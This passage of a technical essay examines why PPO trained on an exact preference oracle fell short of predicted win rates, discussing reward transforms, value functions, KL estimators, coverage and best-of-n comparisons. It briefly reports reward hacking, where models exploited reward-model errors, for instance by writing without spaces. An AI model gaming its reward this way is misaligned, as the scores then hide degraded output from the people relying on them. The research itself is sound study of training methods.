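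Large rewards can also cause trouble through the value function. PPO usually has a parameter λ that controls how much of the final reward reaches earlier tokens directly. For example, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) set λ to 0.95 for Pythia models. If the value function predicts nothing useful, a token 50 places before the end of the response then receives 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%, of the final reward, and a token 200 places before the end receives less than 0.01%. In a long response, the policy therefore learns which early tokens to produce almost entirely through the value function, which must first learn which beginnings lead to good endings.

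Huang and colleagues also clip the value function, so that training doesn't push its predictions to move by more than 0.2 on any one batch. In the toy case with the sharpened judge, a model that learned to write only A would see its average reward against the reference model rise from 0 to 10.7, and the value function would need more than 50 batches to catch up. With the identity, the average reward would rise only from 0.5 to 0.95, and the value function would need three batches. Zhang and Ranganath used their library's defaults for these settings and don't list them, so this is only a possible cause of the failure.

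How the value function is initialised also matters. Huang and colleagues initialise it from the reward model because this gives better gradients early in training. An oracle that only compares pairs doesn't score single responses, so it can't be used in the same way. Zhang and Ranganath don't specify how they initialised their value function.

Rounding can also cause a problem when computing the oracle's rewards. Zhang and Ranganath's formula gives a sharpened probability, which the logit then turns back into log odds. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, any preference above about 97% before sharpening rounds to exactly 1 afterwards, and the log odds of 1 are infinite. A program has to cap such values or work with log odds throughout. The choice affects the rewards of the clearest wins, and they don't describe it.

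### The runs with a bounded reward

If extreme rewards caused the failure, the oracle should do better with the identity, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. It did.

| Dataset | Source of reward, with the identity | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Reward model | 50.4 | 54.3 | 52.0 | 62.0 |
| OpenAssistant | Learned judge | 53.6 | 64.9 | 54.2 | 56.7 |
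| OpenAssistant | Oracle | 52.3 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 52.1 |
| HH | Reward model | 51.7 | 69.9 | 64.6 | 65.7 |
| HH | Learned judge | 43.2 | 65.9 | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| HH | Oracle | 45.1 | 68.4 | 66.4 | 65.3 |

All these runs, including those with the reward model, use a random opponent, so they compare the three sources on equal terms. The collapse seen with the logit does not occur in them. On OpenAssistant, the oracle beat the reward model by 12 and 15 points at β = 0.1 and 0.01 and lost by 10 points at β = 0.001. On HH, it was slightly worse or about equal at the three smaller values of β and 7 points worse at β = 1.

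Averaging over the four values of β gives a fuller picture.

| Dataset | Source of reward | Identity | Log | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Reward model | 54.7 | 60.4 | 62.8 (no opponent) |
| OpenAssistant | Learned judge | 57.3 | 59.8 | 57.5 |
| OpenAssistant | Oracle | 59.3 | 58.9 | 48.4 |
| HH | Reward model | 63.0 | 40.1 | 64.6 (no opponent) |
| HH | Learned judge | 62.3 | 53.9 | 57.3 |
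| HH | Oracle | 61.3 | 44.7 | 49.0 |

Nineteen of the 72 runs ended with a win rate below 50%, and 17 of them used the log or the logit. Both transforms are unbounded. The log gives a reward of about −11 to a response that had a 10% chance of winning before sharpening, and the logit can give extreme rewards in both directions. The learned reward model had the worst average in the table, with the log on HH. So an imperfect classifier can fail just as badly as a perfect one when the reward is extreme.

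The exception to this pattern is OpenAssistant, where the log worked about as well as the identity for the oracle and better for the reward model. So an unbounded reward seems to make failure more likely but not certain.

Opponent noise doesn't explain why the identity did better. In the toy case with the sharpened judge, the ratio of noise variance to signal variance is about 1.1 with the identity and 1 with the logit, so the identity is slightly noisier. The extreme values are the most obvious alternative explanation.

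Even with bounded rewards, the oracle runs didn't come close to the win rate a small β should allow. The best run won 68.4% of comparisons, while best-of-2 with a decisive, consistent judge wins 66.7%. The target distribution at β = 0.1 or below should do much better than best-of-2 if the reference model's responses differ clearly in quality. The training set-up can explain why the oracle did so much worse with the logit than with the identity, but a substantial shortfall probably remains.

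Besides the three identical entries of 69.94 (0.99) in the HH results, two of the learned judge's runs with the logit have the same win rate, 69.15%. Eight of the 36 HH runs ended between 68% and 71%, and none went higher. This clustering strengthens the suspicion that training kept settling on the same narrow kind of response, one that wins about 70% of the time. Sample responses would show whether it did.

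### Choosing the checkpoint and the learning rate

Zhang and Ranganath chose checkpoints by PPO's policy loss, which mainly reflects how closely an update followed its own batch. With a noisy reward, the lowest loss may simply come from the luckiest batch. Choosing this way could then select a model from early in training, before it had learned much, or from just after a bad update.

Their own theory suggests a better way to choose checkpoints. They claim that when a method optimises win rate directly, a better value of the objective means a better win rate, or at least a better trade-off between win rate and distance from the reference model. DPO lacks this property, so they advise choosing DPO checkpoints by something other than the loss. But PPO's policy loss isn't the objective either, so the same advice should apply to PPO. They could have used the oracle to measure each checkpoint's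 win rate on validation prompts. They don't report the win rates of the versions they rejected, so readers can't tell how much the selection rule they used lowered the final win rate.

The learning rate of 10⁻⁶ was the highest of the three tried on OpenAssistant, so a higher one might have worked better. The best learning rate could also differ between HH and OpenAssistant, between β = 1 and β = 0.001, and between a smooth learned score and a reward that jumps from −11 to 11.

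Çağatan and Akgün (2025) found in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that the right learning rate depends strongly on the penalty. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with RLOO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. With a KL penalty, the 2.8-billion-parameter model trained stably and improved at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. When they replaced the penalty with a bonus for varied output, which doesn't depend on the reference model, the same model deteriorated even at 5 × 10⁻⁸, a rate 20 times lower. Zhang and Ranganath's KL penalty (β = 0.001) is so weak that their runs may resemble the runs without a KL penalty more than those with one. The comparison is loose, because Çağatan and Akgün used a different algorithm and task, ran each setting with one seed, and trained on a learned reward that the model could exploit.

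Çağatan and Akgün also tried to include HH in their study but gave up. They couldn't reproduce the published DPO results with the official code. When they used the DPO implementation in TRL, the library that Zhang and Ranganath used, results varied widely from run to run and didn't improve on supervised fine-tuning. This is a further reason not to rely much on any single HH number.

The library's default settings may also have changed β during training. Some PPO implementations adjust β to keep the KL divergence near a chosen value. If the defaults did this, the four values of β would only have been starting points, which would help explain why β correlated so weakly with the win rate. Zhang and Ranganath don't mention any such adjustment.

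### Earlier evidence that details decide PPO's results

The suspicion that PPO failed for mundane reasons has precedents. The closest comes from Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, who wanted to know why PPO did badly in academic comparisons while the best-known commercial chatbots relied on it. They started from a basic version of PPO with a batch size of 64 and added three changes, one at a time:

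- **Advantage normalisation** standardises the advantages in each batch.
- **A larger batch** averages out more of the noise in each update.
- **A moving reference model** slowly follows the trained model, so the KL penalty no longer ties training to the original one.

They tested each version on HH dialogues, using a learned reward, and on programming problems from the APPS benchmark. On APPS, the reward was 10 if the program passed all the test cases and 0 otherwise, which they describe as nearly perfect feedback. The APPS columns below give the share of problems the model solved within five attempts, at three levels of difficulty. The HH column gives the average score from a separate reward model.

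| Version | HH score | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Basic PPO with a nearly exact reward cut the share of introductory problems the model solved by more than half. Later versions used the same reward, and the last one beat the original model at every level. A decline in performance when training on a correct reward therefore does not prove that the objective is impossible to optimise.

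On HH, the same three changes made little difference. Basic PPO with a learned reward already achieved almost all of the gain. This resembles Zhang and Ranganath's results with the logit, where PPO worked with smooth learned scores but failed with large, abrupt ones. A reward of 0 or 10 is about as abrupt as one that jumps between −11 and 11.

The parallel has limits. Zhang and Ranganath already used a batch size of 128, twice that of Xu and colleagues' basic version, and their library may already have standardised the advantages. Moving the reference model also changes the objective, because the KL penalty then measures distance from a different model, so the last row doesn't show better optimisation of the original objective. Tuning didn't help every model, either. The results in the table are for a model with 34 billion parameters. With 13 billion, tuned PPO raised the introductory score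 from 33.7% to 36.4%, but with 7 billion it slightly lowered the score, from 30.0% to 29.4%. A small model seldom writes a correct program, so most of its attempts get the same reward of 0 and give PPO little to learn from, even with better settings.

Xu and colleagues also ranked the methods differently from Zhang and Ranganath. On HH, GPT-4 preferred the tuned PPO model's response in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%, and the rest were ties. On APPS, a version of DPO trained on the model's own programs, labelled by the test cases, did worse than the original model at all three sizes. The finding that DPO is easier to optimise than RLHF may therefore depend on the task and on how much work went into tuning PPO.

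Huang and colleagues give the most detailed account of that work. They reproduced an early OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and documented 25 implementation details. Some look trivial, such as giving a fixed reward of −1 to any summary that doesn't end with the special token that marks the end of a text. The reward model only learned to give scores at that token, so its score for such a summary is meaningless.

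With these details in place, PPO worked on Pythia-2.8b, the base model Zhang and Ranganath used, and the trained model outperformed the one OpenAI had released. Huang and colleagues used a batch size of 512, four times Zhang and Ranganath's, and a learning rate three times as high. They trained on a million responses, while Zhang and Ranganath don't report how many their runs used. But good results on summarisation don't show that Huang and colleagues' models came close to their target distributions, since nobody calculated the expected win rates.

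Even this careful version sometimes failed. Huang and colleagues repeated every run with four random seeds, and two of the runs with the smallest model ended at KL divergences of around 50 and 85. They scored higher on the RLHF objective than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The models had learned to write without spaces between words. The reward model's errors made this possible, but among runs with the same reward model size and settings, the seed determined whether it happened.

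### Errors in the KL penalty

A program can also optimise a different objective from the one its developer wrote down. Several papers from 2025 found this problem in the KL penalty.

There are two ways to apply the KL penalty. The first subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from the reward and then runs the reinforcement learning algorithm as usual. The second adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss and differentiates it directly. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that the second method generally produces the wrong gradient and that a number of open-source projects and papers use it. The gradient can be wrong on average even when the estimate is right on average, because changing the model also changes which responses are sampled, and differentiating the estimate ignores that effect.

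The ratio ρ = π_ref(y) / π(y) is a response's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the trained model. Three estimates are in use.

| Estimate | Formula | Average gradient when differentiated as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log ρ | Zero |
| k2 | ½ (log ρ)² | Correct |
| k3 | ρ − 1 − log ρ | That of the forward KL divergence |

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) focuses on k1 and k3, the two common estimates whose average equals the true KL divergence. With k1, the gradient for one response is the gradient of log π(y). This averages to zero because the probabilities sum to 1, so the penalty disappears on average. With k3, the gradient for one response is (1 − ρ) times the gradient of log π(y). The 1 term again averages to zero, and the −ρ term averages to the gradient of the KL divergence taken over the reference model's responses instead of the trained model's.

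The error in the k3 penalty changes where training ends. In the toy case at β = 1, the correct penalty leads to 54% A, 30% B and 16% C, with a win rate of 68.6%. The k3 penalty leads to 64% A, 21% B and 15% C, with a win rate of about 73%, because it lets the model move further from the reference model. A win rate calculated from the objective would therefore be wrong for a program that uses the k3 penalty, even if the reward and the optimisation were perfect.

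The choice of estimate also affects stability. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compares all three while training diffusion language models, which don't write their text strictly from left to right, and only k2 was stable. With k1, the model drifted without restraint and the gradients grew uncontrollably. With k3, the gradients spiked suddenly, which can happen because the ratio ρ becomes enormous when the trained model makes a response much rarer.

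Choosing one token affects which tokens come later, and so how much KL penalty the model will incur for the rest of the response. According to *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, some programs make the further mistake of ignoring this effect, so they compute only part of the gradient.

These errors probably didn't affect Zhang and Ranganath's runs. Çağatan and Akgün describe subtracting the penalty from the reward as the standard implementation and cite TRL as an example. Such an error would also have affected RLHF and the oracle runs alike, so it couldn't easily explain why only the oracle failed. These errors matter more when comparing papers, because the same β may stand for different penalties.

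### Different probabilities for the same token

Before the first update on a batch, every probability ratio in PPO should be exactly 1. Huang and colleagues disable dropout because it makes these ratios wrong from the start. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, so the same model gives the same token a different probability each time. The KL penalty is then wrong too, because it uses the same probabilities.

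Smaller discrepancies can arise without any randomness. To process texts of different lengths together, programs add filler tokens, on the left when generating text and often on the right when training a reward model. The side wouldn't matter in exact arithmetic, but Huang and colleagues found that the difference shifted their largest reward model's average reward by about 0.0005, which is negligible.

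Discrepancies in token probabilities could matter more, because they multiply across a response. An error of 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, grows to 22% over 200 tokens. Random errors would largely cancel. PPO's clip applies to one token at a time, so a 0.1% error would hardly affect it. The risk is greater when one program generates the responses and another computes the gradients, since their rounding may differ systematically. Zhang and Ranganath don't report checking for such a mismatch, but nothing in their results suggests one.

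### Whether a fragile method has an optimisation problem

One reply is that a method that needs this much care does have an optimisation problem. Zhang and Ranganath used a popular library, a common algorithm and a reasonable search over learning rates. They ran a separate search for PPO, while DPO and supervised fine-tuning reused the settings they had chosen for the reference model. Supervised fine-tuning still performed about as well as expected, and so did DPO at large β. A developer choosing a method faces this difference in reliability whatever its cause.

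What developers should change depends on the cause. If the objective is too flat, as Razin and colleagues' theory suggests it can be, they need a different reward or a different objective. If the cause is a noisy opponent, a small batch or a poor choice of checkpoint, they can keep both and fix the training set-up. Xu and colleagues' first two changes turned a collapse into a modest gain without altering the reward or the penalty.

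The training set-up explains the oracle runs' results better than it explains RLHF's original shortfall. RLHF had no random opponent, and its learned scores were probably less extreme than the oracle's log odds, yet it fell well short of its expected win rate on OpenAssistant. The only parts of the set-up that could have caused this shortfall are the settings that all the runs shared: the batch size, the learning rate, the length of training, the library's defaults and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Zhang and Ranganath varied only the learning rate, so their results can't show how much of RLHF's shortfall better settings would have removed.

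## The view that the prediction is too high

A model can also fall short because the predicted win rate is unrealistically high. The prediction assumes that the model produces the ideal distribution for every prompt, which a real network trained on limited samples may be unable to do. Zhang and Ranganath don't raise this objection, which is mostly inferred from their formula and supported in places by theory that other researchers developed for related problems.

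### Whether the network can represent the target

The derivation assumes each prompt's probabilities can take any values. But a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that helps on one prompt can hurt on another.

Suppose two prompts each have a long and a short answer, and the reference model writes each answer half the time. The judge prefers the long answer on one prompt and the short answer on the other, with a score difference of 2 in both cases. At β = 1, the target writes the better answer 88% of the time and has an expected win rate of 64.5%. A network that couldn't distinguish the two prompts would win 50% on average, however often it wrote the long answer.

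Pythia-2.8b can distinguish most prompts, but a milder version of the problem remains. The formula uses the oracle's preferences on the evaluation prompts, while the model was trained only on other prompts.

Writing one token at a time adds a further difficulty. A language model can in principle express any distribution over texts this way, but the target's next-token probabilities depend on what comes later:

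π*(next token | text so far) ∝ π_ref(next token | text so far) × average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations

Suppose 1% of the continuations of one opening earn a reward of 5 and the rest earn 0, while every continuation of another opening earns 1. At β = 1, the target slightly favours the safe opening. At β = 0.5, it favours the risky one by a factor of 30. To match the target, the network would have to recognise from the opening alone that 1% of its continuations are excellent. This suggests that the target becomes harder to represent as β shrinks.

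Theoretical work usually assumes that this problem does not arise. Yang and colleagues do allow for an "expressiveness gap", the largest error left in the log probability ratios of the labelled pairs when the network fits the preferences as well as it can. They expect this gap to be small for networks with more parameters than necessary.

The best evidence comes from *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024), which used the same base model, Pythia-2.8b, and one of the same datasets, HH. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses in HH, then used an existing reward model as the ground truth for further training and evaluation. They report win rates of around 85% over this starting point with DPO, the related method IPO, and their own method, BoNBoN. None of Zhang and Ranganath's reinforcement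 learning runs on HH exceeded 71%. The judges and reference models differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a network of this size can clearly represent a large improvement.

Gui and colleagues also tried two ways of training a model to match the distribution of best-of-n responses. Supervised fine-tuning on the best of eight responses would reproduce this distribution with unlimited data, but it barely improved on the reference model. BoNBoN, which adds a second loss comparing the best response with the worst, did far better. The network could represent the improvement in both cases, so the difference came from the training method.

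But a high win rate doesn't prove that a model matches its target. The DPO and IPO models with win rates comparable to BoNBoN's wrote responses nearly twice as long as before. Many distributions have the same win rate, and reaching one of them is easier than reaching the target.

### Responses the reference model almost never writes

At small β, the target puts most of its probability on a few of the best responses, which may be rare under the reference model. In the toy case, the reference model writes A 10% of the time, so the target's KL divergence from it approaches ln 10, or 2.30 nats (the unit for KL divergence with natural logarithms), as β approaches 0. If A appeared on average only once in 10,000 draws from the reference model, the limit would be 9.21 nats.

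Coverage is how well the responses sampled in training represent those with high probability under the target. A simple measure is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the target to its probability under the model that supplies the samples. A larger ratio means worse coverage. In the toy case, the ratio is 5.4 at β = 1 and approaches 10 as β shrinks.

Training can improve coverage if it keeps sampling from the current model, as PPO does. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for a version of DPO that generates and labels new pairs in each round. If the batch is large enough, the first update moves the model closer to the target. The new model writes the favoured responses more often, so the next batch is more informative.

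The theory assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a simple kind of model that can represent the target exactly. Under these assumptions, the number of labels needed to reduce the error to ε grows as C × ln(1/ε), where C measures how poor the coverage can be. A method that uses only pairs from the original model needs at least about C/ε² labels in the worst case. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, these come to about 5C and 10,000C labels.

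Each batch must still be larger than a threshold that depends on C. Kim and colleagues cite earlier worst-case results in which any method starting from the reference model needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with 1/β. In that worst case, the best response is so rare that the method is unlikely to sample it even once. Sampling from the current model therefore speeds up learning once good examples appear, but it doesn't guarantee that they appear. Even when they do, the model learns rare responses slowly at first.

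*The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) studies learners that try to match a target distribution of the same form as RLHF's, and measures their error by KL divergence. It builds on a result by Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh that matching such a target can take much less exploration than finding the single best option. Coverage should therefore matter most at very small β, where matching the target is nearly the same as finding the best response.

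A high win rate also doesn't require very rare responses. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyses a procedure that keeps drawing responses until one passes a quality threshold. If a share q of the reference model's responses pass, the win rate is 1 − q/2 and the KL divergence is ln(1/q). With q = 10%, the win rate is 95% and the KL divergence is 2.30 nats. With a decisive judge, a model could therefore reach that win rate by writing only the kind of response that the reference model already writes one time in ten. A batch of 128 responses would initially contain about 13 of these. Poor coverage could explain why training misses the last few percentage points, but it is a weak explanation for a model whose win rate stops at around 65%.

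A limited number of labels also lowers what training can achieve. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proves matching upper and lower bounds on how far DPO falls short of the best value of the RLHF objective. The shortfall depends on which pairs people label, because some pairs reveal more than others about the parameters that affect the result. The formula for the expected win rate uses the judge's exact preferences and so leaves out this loss, which could make the prediction too high for DPO and for RLHF with a learned reward. This explains less about the runs with the oracle as reward, because the oracle can judge every new response.

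### Estimating the prediction from a few responses

The exact formula averages over everything the reference model might write. In practice, a program has to estimate it from n sampled responses per prompt, and Zhang and Ranganath don't report n. With responses y₁ to yₙ, the natural estimate for one prompt is

Σ g(yᵢ) w(yᵢ) / Σ g(yᵢ)

where g is a response's weight and w is its chance of beating a response from the reference model.

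On average, this estimate equals the win rate of a procedure that draws n responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to g, not the win rate of the target. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies this procedure. The procedure becomes ordinary best-of-n as the temperature (here β) falls to zero, and it gets close to the target only when n is large. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) likewise notes that a sampling bias remains unless n is large enough.

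These average estimates from the toy case show how large the bias can be. They assume that g and w are known exactly for every response drawn.

| Responses drawn | β = 1 | β close to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.8% | 62.6% |
| 16 | 65.2% | 80.3% |
| 64 | 67.8% | 87.2% |
| True expected win rate | 68.6% | 87.2% |

Four draws miss A about 66% of the time, and when they do, the estimate gives A no weight. When β is very small, the estimate becomes a best-of-four estimate that averages 0.626 when the true value is 0.872, so the prediction is too low. If this error affected Zhang and Ranganath's plot, the real gap between RLHF and its target would be larger than the one they show.

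Using too few opponents can instead make the estimate too high. Suppose a program compares each response with its own single opponent and uses that comparison to calculate both g and w. With many draws and a tiny β, it gives nearly all the weight to the most favorable pairing, A against C. The estimate then approaches 93.1%, the chance that A beats C, although the true expected win rate is 87.2%. Zhang and Ranganath used one opponent per response in training, but they don't specify how many they used for the prediction. Without knowing both the number of responses and the number of opponents per response, we can't tell whether their plotted values are too high or too low.

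### Best-of-n as a check that needs no training

Best-of-n is a way to test whether a high predicted win rate is realistic, because it selects only among responses that the reference model wrote.

When all the responses are distinct and the judge always ranks them in the same order, the two-thirds win rate of best-of-2 generalises to n/(n + 1) for best-of-n. The opponent wins only if its response is the best of the n + 1, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1).

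Gui and colleagues compared this with the highest win rate possible at the same KL divergence from the reference model. The optimal distribution multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(cQ), where Q is the share of the reference model's responses that that response beats and c sets how far the distribution moves from the reference model. This is the target for the identity transform, with c = 1/β. Their formulas give the following values.

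| n | Best-of-n win rate | KL from reference | Highest win rate at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 67.6% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 80.4% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 | 89.0% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 94.1% |

Best-of-n is therefore less than one point below the optimum, and the difference shrinks as n grows. A policy can reach a win rate near 90% without moving very far from the reference model.

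Beirami and colleagues show that n/(n + 1) is only an upper bound on the win rate of best-of-n when responses can repeat or tie. The usual formula for its KL divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is also only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely responses, best-of-n never wins more than 75% of the time, and its KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, however large n is. Both bounds are nearly exact when every response is rare and n is small enough that repeats are unlikely, as is often true of long texts.

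An undecided judge lowers the win rate further. In the toy case, the formula gives 80% for best-of-four. Repeated responses reduce this to 74%, even if the judge always prefers the better response. The actual judge's indecision reduces it further, to 62.6%.

In this case, best-of-n is also no longer close to optimal. Best-of-four has a KL divergence of 0.50, and an RLHF target at about the same distance wins 66% of the time. Best-of-four almost never writes C, which adds to the KL divergence but barely raises the win rate, because the judge only slightly prefers B to C. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives another three-response example, where best-of-n gets close to the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence only at about n = 50. The result by Gui and colleagues concerns win rate, not average reward.

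Zhang and Ranganath could have run this check with their own oracle, but they don't report doing so. For each of the 100 test prompts, they could have drawn eight responses from the reference model, ranked them by their average result against a separate set of responses, and compared the top one with a fresh response. If the top response won close to 89% of the time, an expected win rate near that figure would be a fair standard. If it won only 60%, the oracle's preferences between the responses would be weak or would not form a consistent ranking. A much higher prediction would then depend on very rare responses or be an error.

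### DPO as evidence that the target is within reach

The main reply to all these doubts is DPO's result in Zhang and Ranganath's experiment. DPO has the same target as RLHF under Bradley-Terry, and at large β it roughly reached the expected win rate. At those values of β, the network can evidently represent a model that wins about as often as predicted, and generalize well enough to new prompts. RLHF still fell well short at the same values, so limits on what the network can represent can't explain the whole gap.

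DPO's success also suggests that the prediction isn't far too high at large β, because a trained model would be unlikely to match it if it were. The match could be a coincidence, since DPO can miss its target and still have the predicted win rate. But supervised fine-tuning also performed about as well as its own formula predicted, so a large error common to all the predictions is less likely.

Yang and colleagues treat DPO and RLHF as equivalent under a condition that is most likely to fail at large β, where DPO matched the prediction. But under Bradley-Terry, the two methods have the same target even when that condition fails. A stronger objection is that the oracle may violate Bradley-Terry, in which case the targets could differ.

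The comparison also provides little evidence about coverage, because DPO's stored responses could have included good ones that the reference model rarely generates. Poor coverage could therefore have limited RLHF more than DPO, although this should matter least at large β, where the target is closest to the reference model.

At small β, DPO fell short too, so its results aren't evidence that a model can reach the target. The target may be hard to represent, its best responses may be too rare to find, and the estimate of its win rate is least reliable in this range. If the estimate is accurate, the expected win rate is still correct for the ideal distribution, but it is a less reasonable prediction of what a 2.8-billion-parameter model can achieve in a limited training run.

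## What other experiments with exact rewards show

A limited search in late 2026 found no replication of Zhang and Ranganath's oracle test, but other researchers have trained on exact or nearly exact rewards. Their results help to choose between the explanations because each explanation predicts something different. If the random opponent and the extreme log odds made the oracle runs fail, training on an exact reward that scores one response at a time should work. If training stops short of the target distribution, responses sampled from the target without any training should beat the trained model's. If the cause was a small model or a dated training recipe, the gap should shrink with newer models and recipes.

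### Scoring one response at a time

Rafailov and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2023, in the paper that introduced DPO. They trained GPT-2-large, an early OpenAI language model, to continue film reviews favourably from their first two to eight tokens. An existing sentiment classifier provided the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier labelled the better one in each of the six possible pairs. DPO trained on the resulting 150,000 pairs. One version of PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs, and another used the classifier itself as the reward.

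The researchers ran two versions of PPO with the classifier as the reward. One was an off-the-shelf implementation with default settings, and the other used normalised rewards, tuned settings and batches of 1,024 responses. They varied the target KL divergence from the reference model between runs, and measured the average true reward and the KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO reached a higher true reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier.

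This comparison reveals a shortfall without any calculation of the target. No distribution has a higher average reward than the target at the same KL divergence from the reference model, so if DPO's model has a higher average reward than PPO's at the same divergence, PPO's model can't be at its optimum. Neither reward mismatch nor a random opponent can be the reason, because the reward was exact and the classifier scored each review on its own. DPO did better even though its labels contained less information than the reward. They always favoured the more positive review, so they recorded the order of two reviews but not how far apart they were.

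Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the baseline is part of the problem. At the target policy, reward minus the KL penalty equals β log Z for every response to a prompt, but β log Z varies a lot between prompts. For example, a review that opens with "I hated" will rarely end up favourable, so its β log Z is low. They argue that the gradient can be very noisy if β log Z isn't subtracted, and that the value function PPO uses as a baseline can be hard to train. Earlier projects instead subtracted the score of a human-written response, which amounts to estimating β log Z from one sample. That response is the same every time the prompt comes up, unlike the random opponents in Zhang and Ranganath's oracle runs.

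The experiment doesn't settle whether an exact reward helps PPO. Rafailov and colleagues show the rewards only as curves and don't discuss whether PPO did better with the classifier or with the reward model. Writing a positive film review is also a much simpler task than answering arbitrary questions.

A second experiment from the same year does compare the two kinds of reward. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model replaces the human labellers. Their labeller was PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model. In the standard version, it chose between two summaries of a Reddit post, and they trained a reward model on its choices. In the direct version, it rated each new summary from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average rating under its own probabilities, rescaled to lie between −1 and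 1. If it gave 7 and 8 a probability of one half each, for example, the average was 7.5 before rescaling.

Human judges preferred the direct version's summaries to the supervised fine-tuned model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard version's. They preferred the direct version's summaries to the standard version's 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues think the direct version did better because it skips copying the labeller's preferences into a second model, and because a reward model becomes less accurate as the language model's responses change.

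Lee and colleagues' result is the opposite of what Zhang and Ranganath found when they removed the reward model. The direct ratings were bounded and smooth and involved no opponent, so the contrast supports the view that the form of the oracle's reward caused much of the trouble in Zhang and Ranganath's experiment. But the experiments differ in other ways. Lee and colleagues used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. Their labeller, PaLM 2 XS, was also far from an oracle, since people judged the results and it agreed with human labels on only 62.7% of summary pairs. The direct version also had the labeller rate single summaries instead of choosing between two, so removing the reward model was not the only change.

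The ground-truth runs by Razin and colleagues, which also scored single responses, improved their model too, though slowly.

A more recent experiment used the same oracle for the labels and the final evaluation, as Zhang and Ranganath did. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that judge their own answers and then train on preference pairs built from those judgements. The oracle was GPT-5. On safety questions, Llama-3.1-8B's judgements initially agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. Training on them raised the average quality of its answers, as scored by GPT-5, from 89.9% to 92.2%. When the researchers corrected some of the wrong judgements, quality rose to 95.6%. When they instead flipped correct judgements with a probability of 60%, it fell to 55.6%.

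A more accurate reward clearly helped in this experiment. The method learns from preference pairs, as DPO does, so the result isn't evidence about PPO, but it makes it unlikely that exact preferences are inherently hard to learn from.

### Sampling from the target

Since the target distribution has a known formula, a program can sample from it without training the language model. The obstacle is computing Z, which is a sum over every possible response. QAlign, the method Faria and Smith (2025) introduce in *Sample, Don't Search*, avoids this computation by using a Markov chain, a sequence in which each response depends only on the previous one.

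1. The reference model writes a response.
2. The program picks a random position in the response, keeps the text before it, and has the reference model write a new ending.
3. The program accepts the new response with the probability below, and otherwise keeps the old one.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times.

acceptance probability = min{ 1, exp( (r(new) − r(old)) / β ) × length(old) / length(new) }

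Z cancels because the rule depends only on how much more likely one response is than the other. The rule includes the length ratio because a longer response has more places to cut, so the program picks each place less often.

The toy case shows why the chain settles on the target. If each response is a single token, every step proposes a complete new response from the reference model. At β = 1, the target probability is 54% for A and 30% for B. From B, the chain proposes A 10% of the time and always accepts it. From A, it proposes B 50% of the time but accepts only one in nine of those proposals, because A's score is higher by 2.20. Moves from B to A make up 30% × 10%, or 3%, of all steps, and moves from A to B make up 54% × 50% × 1/9, which is also 3%. Because these flows are equal, a chain that has reached the target stays there.

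Faria and Smith applied QAlign to the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They compared it with a version that Tülu 3's developers had trained with DPO on 271,000 preference pairs, the same data used to train QAlign's reward model. Each method produced 1,024 responses per question, and the most common answer became the final one. IFEval's questions have no single right answer, so the final answer there was the response most similar to the others. The last column gives results for a simpler method, which draws independent responses from the fine-tuned model and weights each one's vote by exp(r/β).

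| Benchmark | QAlign | DPO model, majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 58.0% | 55.8% | 53.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.8% | 87.9% | 85.2% |
| TruthfulQA (misleading questions) | 51.5% | 45.4% | 46.1% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 62.5% | 62.7% | 62.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 75.4% | 76.2% | 49.5% |
| Average | 67.1% | 65.6% | 59.2% |

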